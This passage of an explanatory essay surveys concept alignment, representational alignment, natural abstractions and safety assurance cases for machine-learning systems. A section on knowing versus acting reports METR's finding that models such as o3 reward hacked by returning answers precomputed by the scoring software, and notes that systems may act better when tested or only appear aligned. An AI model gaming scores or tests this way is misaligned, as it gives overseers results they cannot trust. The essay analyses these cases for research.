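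The conclusion applies only to the task. A robot that closes a gate whenever a cow approaches may recognise every cow and still close the gate on a dog if dogs were not part of the task.

### Behaviour and how a situation is represented

Premise 1 is true by construction for a neural network, because two photographs with identical activations get the same answer. It is more informative about people, whose behaviour is often a machine's only evidence of what they want.

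Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches somebody act and infers how much that person values each outcome. If R stands for these values and ζ for the path the person took, the standard method uses Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R)·P(R).

To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer normally assumes that the person knows what every action will lead to. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. Their observer also infers the person's construal T̃, a simplified picture of what each action does:

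P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃)·P(R, T̃).

In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The formal part of the paper limits how much this mistake can cost. If one machine learns what to do with the construal and another without it, their total rewards on the real task differ by at most

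γ·R_max/(1 − γ)² · max‖T − T̃‖₁,

where R_max is the largest reward or penalty for a single step, γ is a number below 1 that discounts later steps, and the last factor is the largest gap between what an action does and what the person thinks it does. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight and infer that the risk grows quickly with the gap. But an upper bound says only that the loss can't be larger. Alice believes that the door would keep her outside when it would in fact let her in, which makes the gap 2, the largest possible value. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound is 180. Total rewards then lie between −10 and 10, so no two of them can differ by more than 20, and the bound is vacuous for the paper's own example.

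The simulations are better evidence. In them, walkers crossed three grids containing blocks, some of which had notches that a walker could pass through. One walker preferred a pink goal but ignored the notches, so it found no way to that goal in two of the grids and went to the yellow goal instead. In the third grid it went to the pink goal. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the method that also inferred the walker's construal gave the correct answer, pink.

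A hundred people then watched the same paths. In this difficult case, 70% of them identified the walker's preference, and in each of the other three cases at least 98% did. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the new method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but these figures are very uncertain because there were only four cases. The instructions had also told participants that walkers might overlook notches, so it is unclear whether people would have considered this unprompted. The new method chose between only two construals, both supplied by the researchers. Somebody watching a real pedestrian would have to consider many more, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge.

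The lesson applies to any system that learns from its users' behavior. If a farmer leaves a gate open because he hasn't seen the calf behind him, the system would be wrong to infer that he wants the calf to escape.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue more generally in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. Young children, for example, think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who both want equal shares may therefore disagree about which shares are equal.

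A shared vocabulary also doesn't prove that two speakers share concepts. The paper cites the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and more pointing can't settle which, because wherever there is one there is the other. But this puzzle applies to conversations between people too, and engineers don't have to solve it, because a network that represented "undetached cow part" would separate the company's photographs exactly as "cow" does. The dangerous mismatches are those that change an answer somewhere. In another of the paper's examples, a classifier's "wolf" label tracked the snow behind the wolves.

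### Human-like representations

A probe can test premise 2 for "cow", because people can label photographs of cows. For a concept such as fairness, it is much harder to decide in advance which cases to label. Some researchers therefore study representational alignment, which is how far two systems agree about which things are similar.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, define alignment as the share of triplets on which people and a network agree. A triplet is a question such as whether a cow is more like a horse than like a goat. People answer directly, and the researchers work out the network's answer from the distances between its activations.

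Their theory treats teaching as communication over a noisy line. A teacher describes a new object by answering triplets, and the student's different representation reverses each answer with probability ε. Each answer then carries only

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information, and the student needs 1/C times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one.

| Agreement between teacher and student | Answers needed, relative to perfect agreement |
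|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 8.4 |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 10% | 1.9 |

A student who disagrees nine times out of ten can reverse every answer and do as well as one who agrees nine times out of ten. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve for learning speed, with the lowest point at 50% agreement.

To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. Models with unusually high or low alignment with these judgements were better at learning new categories from a few examples than models with average alignment. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per category. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on unusual images of familiar categories, averaged over five models.

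| Test images | Most aligned | Average alignment | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

Part of this difference may exist because some models are better overall. After the researchers corrected for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlation between a model's distance from average alignment and its accuracy on these images was between 0.11 and 0.24, or at most 6% of the variation. The results also don't confirm the theory's explanation, because the theory puts the bottom of the curve at 50% agreement, while the researchers measured distance from average alignment, which may not be 50%.

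High alignment isn't necessary for learning well from few examples, since all the models in the BEiT family did so with very low alignment. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that object-recognition models that perform better often agree less with people about similarity, and that a linear transformation fitted to human judgements can narrow the gap. This suggests that many networks have the relevant information but weight it differently than people do, which is compatible with adequate representation.

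Researchers have since changed the alignment of vision models directly. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), they fitted a teacher model to human similarity judgements, used it to produce human-like judgements for a much larger collection of images, and trained other vision models to match those judgements. The trained models agreed more closely with people, learned better from few examples and handled shifted data better. Comparing models before and after such training gives stronger evidence than a correlation across hundreds of models that differ in many other ways.

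Human-like representations may also help a system learn what people value. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied this using 50 descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar each pair was. An agent tried 25 of the actions and received their moral scores as rewards. It then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback. It generalised from the first 25 using a fixed table of similarities between actions, taken from one of 20 language models.

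The closer a model's table was to the human one, the better the agent chose among the new actions. This closeness had a correlation of 0.63 with the average moral score and −0.69 with the number of bad actions (those people had rated below 50). Even the best table had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's similarity judgements. Gradually blending each table with the human one improved results for every model, so the link is probably causal. In 1,000 choices among new actions, the agent took about 18 bad actions with the human table and 438 with a table based only on the length of each description.

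Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other ratings, including honesty and fairness, and found a similar benefit for all of them except difficulty, perhaps because people vary too much in what they find difficult. While agents were still learning about morality, those with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions, although they report that most of these actions scored just under 50 and that very bad ones were rarer. Each value score is an average over 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States, so it can't represent everybody's values.

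A model can have a high overall similarity score and still make a dangerous error. It might agree with people on 99% of comparisons but fail to separate an edible mushroom from a poisonous one. Engineers who care about that distinction have to test it directly. Where people's concepts are poor, as in protein folding, Sucholutsky and Griffiths recommend matching the model to the laws that govern the system instead of to human judgement.

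### Natural abstractions

Nobody can collect labels from every situation in which people will use a system, so premise 3 always goes somewhat beyond the evidence. That would matter less if the structure of the world led any capable learner to acquire certain concepts and apply them to new cases as people do.

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argues that this is often the case. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest very well, but no simple part of it would correspond to "tree". But neural networks with different designs and training data tend to have a unit or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. Somebody across the field can't detect the effects of each molecule's position in a tree, because noise in the air wipes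 them out. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it predicts best by storing the summary.

The essay then extends the idea to human values. Anything that predicts people well needs a summary of people, and Wentworth suggests that their values may be part of that summary, much as branching patterns are part of a summary of trees. If so, a network trained only to predict would acquire a simple representation of human values. Developers could then train it further with feedback about what people want, and using the representation it already had might be the easiest way to score well.

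Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would acquire such a representation. If they did, he gave this path a 10–20% chance of producing an aligned system. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

One reviewer of the essay restated its main idea in terms of sample complexity. If a concept is simple to express using what the network has already learned, it can be picked out with few labels. Suppose a network has a million features and one of them exactly matches the concept. By the finite-class formula, about 370 correct labels are enough to choose a feature with an error of at most 5%, with 99% confidence. The reviewer pointed out that some labels are still necessary, and that somebody still needs a reliable way to relate them to human values. The formula also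 assumes that conditions stay the same, so it can't support premise 3 unless the chosen feature extends correctly to new conditions.

Several objections concern how natural the abstractions are. Another reviewer agreed that different learners often find the same patterns, but attributed this to both the world and the learners' inductive biases, a view that makes naturalness a matter of degree. People and image networks are both biased toward recurring patterns that occupy a compact region, so both have a concept of a tree and neither has a ready-made concept of "head or thumb but no other body part".

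The concepts a system can form also depend on its sensors. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems that explore the same world and are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first could form the concept "blue". A supporter of natural abstractions can reply that the second system lacked the data, but many real systems also lack data that people get from sight, hearing and touch. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected that even people, with nearly identical brains, form different abstractions in different languages, cultures and academic fields.

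A further problem is that it isn't clear what "human values" refers to. The reviewer who gave the example of heads and thumbs noted that it could mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, or what people ordinarily mean by the words. Nobody could recognise the philosopher's conclusions from ten examples. The ordinary meaning is easy to learn from text, but it is full of contradictions, and a system that pursued it might produce a lot of virtue-signalling and little good.

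In a later reply, Wentworth said that nearly everyone had misread him on this point. He was confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less sure about values themselves, since cultures disagree about them far more than about what counts as a tree. Read this way, the hypothesis supports premise 3 reasonably well for "cow" but only weakly for "fair".

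### Extending a concept to new conditions

Even "cow" has unclear cases. A farmer may photograph a plastic cow outside a dairy, a lorry with a cow painted on its side, or a cow-bison hybrid. If the company never decided what the app should do with such photographs, c(x) has no value for them, so there is nothing for a representation to match.

Stuart Armstrong, who has written about this problem since 2020, calls it model splintering when the concepts a system relies on break down in new conditions. His proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, aims to extend a concept safely from the situations in which people defined it to more general ones. The system should keep several versions of the concept that all fit the training data and look for new inputs that they classify differently. It can then ask a person which version to use, or choose an action that is acceptable under all of them. For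 the cow app, one version might require a living animal and another only the shape of a cow. Both would classify every pasture photograph the same way but differ on the painted lorry, so the app should ask a person about the lorry photograph.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to the video game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), they report that their agent learned to get the coin without any new information about rewards in the changed levels.

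The approach works only if the intended concept is among the versions the system considers. This condition was easy to meet in CoinRun, which had only a few plausible goals, one of them involving a conspicuous object. Asking a person also helps only if that person knows the answer. When a broken instrument misleads the developers, as in the weather-station example, their answer may favour the wrong version.

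### Knowing a concept and acting on it

A system can satisfy premises 2 and 3 but fail premise 4, like the waterbird classifiers that encoded the bird but relied mostly on the background. Language models are a more striking case because people can ask them about the concept in words.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described models cheating on programming and research tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. When METR asked the model whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no.

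Its answer is good evidence that the model could apply the concept of an unwanted solution when asked, but not that the concept was active while the model worked on the task. If the activations during the task didn't separate cheating from honest work, then premise 2 failed in those conditions. If they did, the model represented the distinction but acted against it, so premise 4 failed. A probe fitted to activations from the task itself could help tell these cases apart. Restating the user's wishes might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

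Easier tests can miss the difference. Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose among the morally rated actions, and most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run. But morality and reward couldn't conflict in that experiment, because the reward was the moral score. In METR's tasks, cheating earned a high score even though the user didn't want it.

Training on human feedback creates a similar conflict. Any such feedback is a proxy for what people value, because raters make mistakes and judge only what they can see. Wentworth's path to alignment therefore requires labels that are good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to work out how the raters produced them. He accepted that such labels may not exist.

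A rough calculation suggests that it is narrow. Suppose the system has one feature for what people value and another for what raters approve of, and the two disagree in 5% of cases. The chance of seeing no disagreement is 36% with 20 labelled examples, but 0.6% with 100. Every disagreement favours the approval feature, because the labels record approval. A network trained on a lot of human text is likely to have both features, because people often write about what others approve of. So more accurate knowledge of people can also make the proxy easier to learn.

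Wentworth's main worry was that developers would try out many systems and keep those that seemed to do what people wanted. This selects for systems that appear to work, whether or not they actually do, and nothing in his proposal would detect the difference.

Researchers disagree about whether language models' understanding of values makes alignment easier. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes roughly as well as an ordinary person. He thought developers could therefore use such a model to specify which outcomes are good, and that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected this problem to be much harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger of that institute replied that they had always expected capable systems to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making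 a system care about them.

The two sides partly address different premises. Barnett's evidence bears on premise 2, and it is useful in practice because a model that judges well can label far more cases than people can. Yudkowsky and Bensinger's reply concerns premise 4, which no test of understanding can establish. A system trained on another model's judgments might also learn to produce whatever that model approves of, including its mistakes.

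### Trust based on behaviour alone

Perhaps none of these premises is needed. People took aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they had good reason to trust it. Max Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) makes a similar argument about AI, defining trust in a system as the prediction that it will behave as its developers have promised. Shen argues that being able to run the system at will is both necessary and sufficient for this, and that insight into its internal workings is neither. Developers, in Shen's proposal, would provide "behaviour certificates", which collect evidence such as tests on unfamiliar data and proofs that link a model's design to its behaviour.

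This fits much of what researchers have found about internal evidence. A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, and two networks can produce the same image of a skull through very different internal computations. A farmer who wants to know how often the app misses cows on beaches will learn more by testing it on 1,000 beach photographs than by reading a description of layer 12.

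The usual reply is that tests cover only the conditions in which they were run. Rare failures are a problem even when the conditions stay the same. Establishing with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million uses takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. A capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave better during it, which aspirin can't do.

Shen's certificates can include tests outside the training distribution, which answers part of this objection. But somebody has to choose which conditions to test, and internal evidence can help. If an intervention shows that the app's answer depends on green, the company knows to test the app on photos of cows on sand and snow before farmers use it in those conditions.

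Internal evidence has the same limitation, because researchers also fit probes and test interventions on particular photographs. Only a proof covering every input in D would avoid it, and such a proof would need an explicit definition of c, which nobody has for "cow".

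## How safety engineers argue that data and model are sufficient

Safety engineers often have to approve systems that nobody can prove safe. They do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Suppose the company sells its network to a maker of road gates. A gate opens when a car approaches, unless the network detects a cow nearby. If the network misses a cow, it may walk onto the road. The top claim of the assurance case might be that the network misses at most one in 10,000 cows that come near a gate. The stated context lists the farms, cameras and weather the claim covers. Below the top claim are sub-claims, for example that the training photographs were suitable and that the network detects cows in new photographs. Engineers keep dividing these until evidence such as a test report can support each one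 directly. A reviewer can then object to a particular step, for instance by accepting the test results but pointing out that none of the photographs shows snow.

### Separate arguments for data, learning and verification

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building safety cases. The stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. For each stage, engineers fill in a template argument with their own claims and evidence.

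Engineers start by translating a requirement on the whole system into one they can test on the network. For a self-driving car, "identify pedestrians at the crossing" might become a rule that the box the network draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger than necessary. Engineers then write requirements for four properties of the data.

| Property | Question | Example for the gate |
|---|---|---|
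| Relevance | Do the data match the equipment and place of use? | Photographs come from cameras at gate height |
| Completeness | Do they cover the range of conditions? | They include night, fog and snow |
| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | Several people agree on whether there is a cow |
| Balance | Do important groups appear often enough? | No breed makes up nearly all the cows |

Small changes to labels can matter a great deal. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for eye disease that made 30% fewer errors after its developers had three specialists settle their disagreements over labels instead of taking a majority vote. They also cite a kidney-failure model by DeepMind for its unbalanced training data, in which 93.6% of the patients were men.

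Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a network has to recognise 43 road signs at 7 times of day, in 7 kinds of weather and at 8 levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The cow company's 10,000 photographs would be too few to cover each combination even once. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps, but they say engineers must list the gaps and explain why they don't make the system unsafe.

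The data argument is only that a good enough model is possible with these data. For the learning argument, the developers must justify the type of model, its settings and the training process, and show that the model passes their own tests. For the verification argument, people outside the development team test the model on data that the developers have never seen. They look for realistic situations in which it fails, such as a combination of ice, fog and a car on the wrong side of the road. If the developers saw those examples, they could adjust the model to pass them without correcting the general fault.

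### The case for a blood-glucose predictor

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) builds a case of this kind for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and adjusts an insulin pump. A small network predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes from the past hour of readings, insulin doses and meals. The paper divides its top claim into two. The first is that the dosing software is safe if the predictions are accurate, and the second is that the prediction component is safe and effective. The paper works out the second claim for the network's development but not for its deployment.

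All the data came from a simulator with 30 virtual patients. The researchers removed 10 patients because the simulator had produced negative glucose values for them, which are physically impossible. The other 20 supplied about 230,000 readings. The table shows how the researchers judged the main data requirements, assuming that the device is for everyone with type 1 diabetes.

| Requirement | Verdict | Evidence |
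|---|---|---|
| Right type of diabetes | Met | The simulator models type 1 |
| Same data format as a real sensor | Met | The simulator imitates a commercial sensor |
| Patients with frequent low and high glucose | Met | 0.11% of readings are low and 0.14% high |
| A range of meals and exercise | Partly met | Meals vary, but there is no exercise |
| All ages and weights | Violated | No elderly patients and nobody over 118 kg |
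| Similar numbers of each kind of sample | Violated | 99.75% of readings are normal |
| Both sexes and all ethnic groups | Uncertain | None |
| Periods of illness | Uncertain | Depends on whether the simulator models illness |

The verdict on low and high glucose is lenient. Preventing low glucose is one of the device's main purposes, yet low glucose makes up only 0.11% of the data, which at one reading every five minutes is about 21 hours in 800 patient-days.

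On held-out readings, the network's typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, far below the limit of 12 that the researchers had taken from earlier work. They then used formal verification, in which software checks whether a rule holds for every input within stated ranges. The rules came from physiology, for example that insulin lowers glucose and a large meal raises it. When the ranges covered all the values in the data, the network broke every rule they checked. Some violations may be harmless, because the ranges include combinations of values that no patient would have. But the low average error didn't show that the network had learned how the body responds to food and insulin.

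The researchers next narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some of the rules held. One rule required the network to predict a glucose level above 200 after a certain meal. It held when all earlier readings were exactly 180, but failed when they could lie anywhere between 180 and 183. A larger network passed both versions but failed a different rule that the smaller one had passed. A manufacturer couldn't choose its safety requirements this way, because passing a rule that was adjusted to fit the network is weak evidence that the network is safe.

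Formal verification needs only a rule that correct answers obey, not a complete definition of the correct answer. For the gate, engineers could check that the network's answer to a given photograph never changes when the picture gets slightly darker.

### Aviation rules and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on what it calls learning assurance. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or act under their supervision. The applicant first defines the operational design domain, a list of parameters such as altitude, time of day and image brightness, with a permitted range for each. The data must be complete, meaning they cover every part of this domain, and representative, meaning conditions occur in them with the right frequencies.

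To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each one. It acknowledges that this is hard for images, because nobody can list all possible backgrounds, and that most assessments will need expert judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) objects that developers get no further guidance on how to define the domain. This gap is serious because counting examples in the boxes can't reveal a parameter that the engineers left out. If the gate's engineers list weather and time of day but not the ground surface, their data could look complete even if it included no cows on sand.

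EASA also expects applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning limits on how much worse a model may do in operation than in development. EASA acknowledges that the bounds from learning theory are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it points applicants to bounds that are calculated from test results and don't depend on the size of the network. It doesn't yet accept systems that continue learning in operation.

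The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and opened them to public comment. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a further proposal would follow in 2026 to add the specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's (2026) paper for a September conference of aviation authorities lists the 2025 proposal and a June 2026 draft of the concept paper's third issue, but no further proposal.

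The 2025 proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10 on data. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the places and settings where people will use the system. Developers have to record where the data came from and how they were prepared, check for bias, and identify gaps. The article sets no minimum number of examples and no method for measuring completeness, so developers still need something like AMLAS to argue that they comply.

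These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 10 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but under the Act the EU must take such requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

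### How many tests a failure rate needs

For a single finished model, the sample-size formula requires about ln(1/δ)/p independent tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below p, where δ is the accepted chance of being misled. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so engineers need about 3/p tests. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million tests. The gate's target of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, each showing a cow. If the network misses one cow, the requirement rises to about 47,400.

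These numbers are for an average over all conditions. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of the 16,856 road-sign combinations separately would take about 300 tests per combination, or 5 million in total. The tests also apply to only one fixed network, so in principle the company has to repeat them whenever it retrains the network.

The result holds only if the tests come from the same conditions as later use. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include the risk of a change in the calculation. Let q be the share of uses outside the tested conditions. Tests give no information about those uses, so the researchers assume that the system fails every time. If testing shows a failure rate of at most p, the overall rate is then at most

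p(1 − q) + q.

Suppose 1% of the cows come to the gate in snow, and none of the 30,000 test photographs showed snow. The bound rises from 0.01% to 1.01%, about a hundred times the target. Even ten million more tests without snow couldn't bring it below 1%.

Kläs and colleagues give the example of a network that detects stop signs on German roads. The engineers want 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of them. With 100,000 test images, the network passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. If 0.05% of uses are out of scope, perhaps because the driver has crossed into France, the allowance for German roads falls to 0.15%, and the network may miss only about 105. The estimate of how many uses are out of scope usually has to come partly from experts, so even this statistical argument depends on judgement.

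### When collected data cannot validate a model

The 3/p rule assumes that engineers can choose test cases at random from the conditions of use. Many developers instead collect data passively, by taking whatever people upload, rate or publish. In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) asks when such data can validate a model.

Suppose a service predicts how much each user would like each film. If users differ only in how generous they are, one rating of a well-known film may be enough to predict all of a user's other ratings. But if their tastes for action and for romance vary independently, a user who has rated only one action film could love romances or hate them, and the data fit both equally well. Testing the model on more of the collected ratings can't show which is true, because this user hasn't rated any romances.

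Nickel's theorem extends this to k separate tastes, or more exactly to a ratings table of rank k. Its test removes every user and film with fewer than k ratings, then repeats this with the ratings that remain until there is nothing more to remove. If the test removes any user, infinitely many tables of rank k or less fit all the collected ratings but disagree about the missing ones. No estimate based on the collected ratings can then determine a model's error over the whole table, even one that corrects for differences in film popularity.

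Most people contribute little to social data, so the condition quickly becomes hard to meet. Nickel calculates the share of users with enough ratings, using figures that match a well-known collection of book ratings.

| Rank | Users with enough ratings |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 20 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

Nickel also fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings, and all of them matched the known ratings closely. But for missing ratings, the median difference between two tables was 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair. Coverage also varied between groups. At rank 60, 67% of technicians met the condition, but only 14% of homemakers did.

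The theorem assumes that all tables that fit the data are equally likely, and it weights every user-film pair equally. A service that cares only about films its users would choose anyway has an easier task, and Nickel agrees that ordinary testing can work for it. Nickel argues that the same problem affects language models that answer questions about all possible facts, because their test questions come from facts that people have chosen to publish.

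Engineers can also use the theorem to decide which data to collect. A few ratings from the users and films that the procedure removes first would help more than millions more ratings of popular films. Similarly, the gate company would learn more by paying for photographs taken on winter nights than by waiting for farmers to send in more photographs of summer pastures.

### Combining the evidence

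None of these methods is usually enough alone, so Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, proposes combining four kinds of evidence: measured failure rates, targeted tests of known weaknesses, safeguards during operation, and improvements to the design. A safeguard's diagnostic coverage is the share of the network's errors that it catches.

Suppose the gate also has a heat sensor that catches 90% of the cows the network misses. The network then needs a failure rate of only 0.1% to meet the overall target of 0.01%, and 3,000 tests without a miss are enough to show this. To show with the same confidence that the sensor catches 90%, the company must test it on 29 cows the network missed, and the sensor must catch them all. But if the network misses one cow in 1,000, collecting 29 misses takes about 29,000 random photographs, so the total is hardly lower than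 before. The engineers could deliberately look for difficult cases, but the sensor might do better or worse on those than on the network's errors in ordinary use.

Burton gives measures of a network's internals only a supporting role, because they may not directly measure the causes of failure. But in a pedestrian-detection example, some false alarms come from spurious correlations in the training data. Burton proposes changing the training set and lists "conceptual disentanglement", or how well the network keeps concepts apart, as the metric for checking this fix. The AMLAS learning argument relies on test results and a log of the developers' decisions, and the glucose case uses no probes or interventions. It is unclear whether any published assurance case has relied on evidence from a network's internals.

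Such evidence could help most where tests are missing. If changing the network's signal for "grass" left its answers the same, while changing its signal for "cow" reversed them, this would support the sub-claim that "cow", and not a proxy, governs the answers. Assuming that the network misses every cow in snow might then be too pessimistic. If the engineers could justify a miss rate of 10% there, the bound would fall from 1.01% to 0.11%. But there is no established way to turn an intervention's result into a failure rate.

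Using the activations in a safeguard would be easier. Burton mentions monitors that look for unusual activations while a system is running. Such a monitor could keep the gate shut whenever the network's activations differed greatly from those seen in testing. Engineers could measure what share of the missed cows the monitor catches, as they would for the heat sensor, without first settling what the activations represent.
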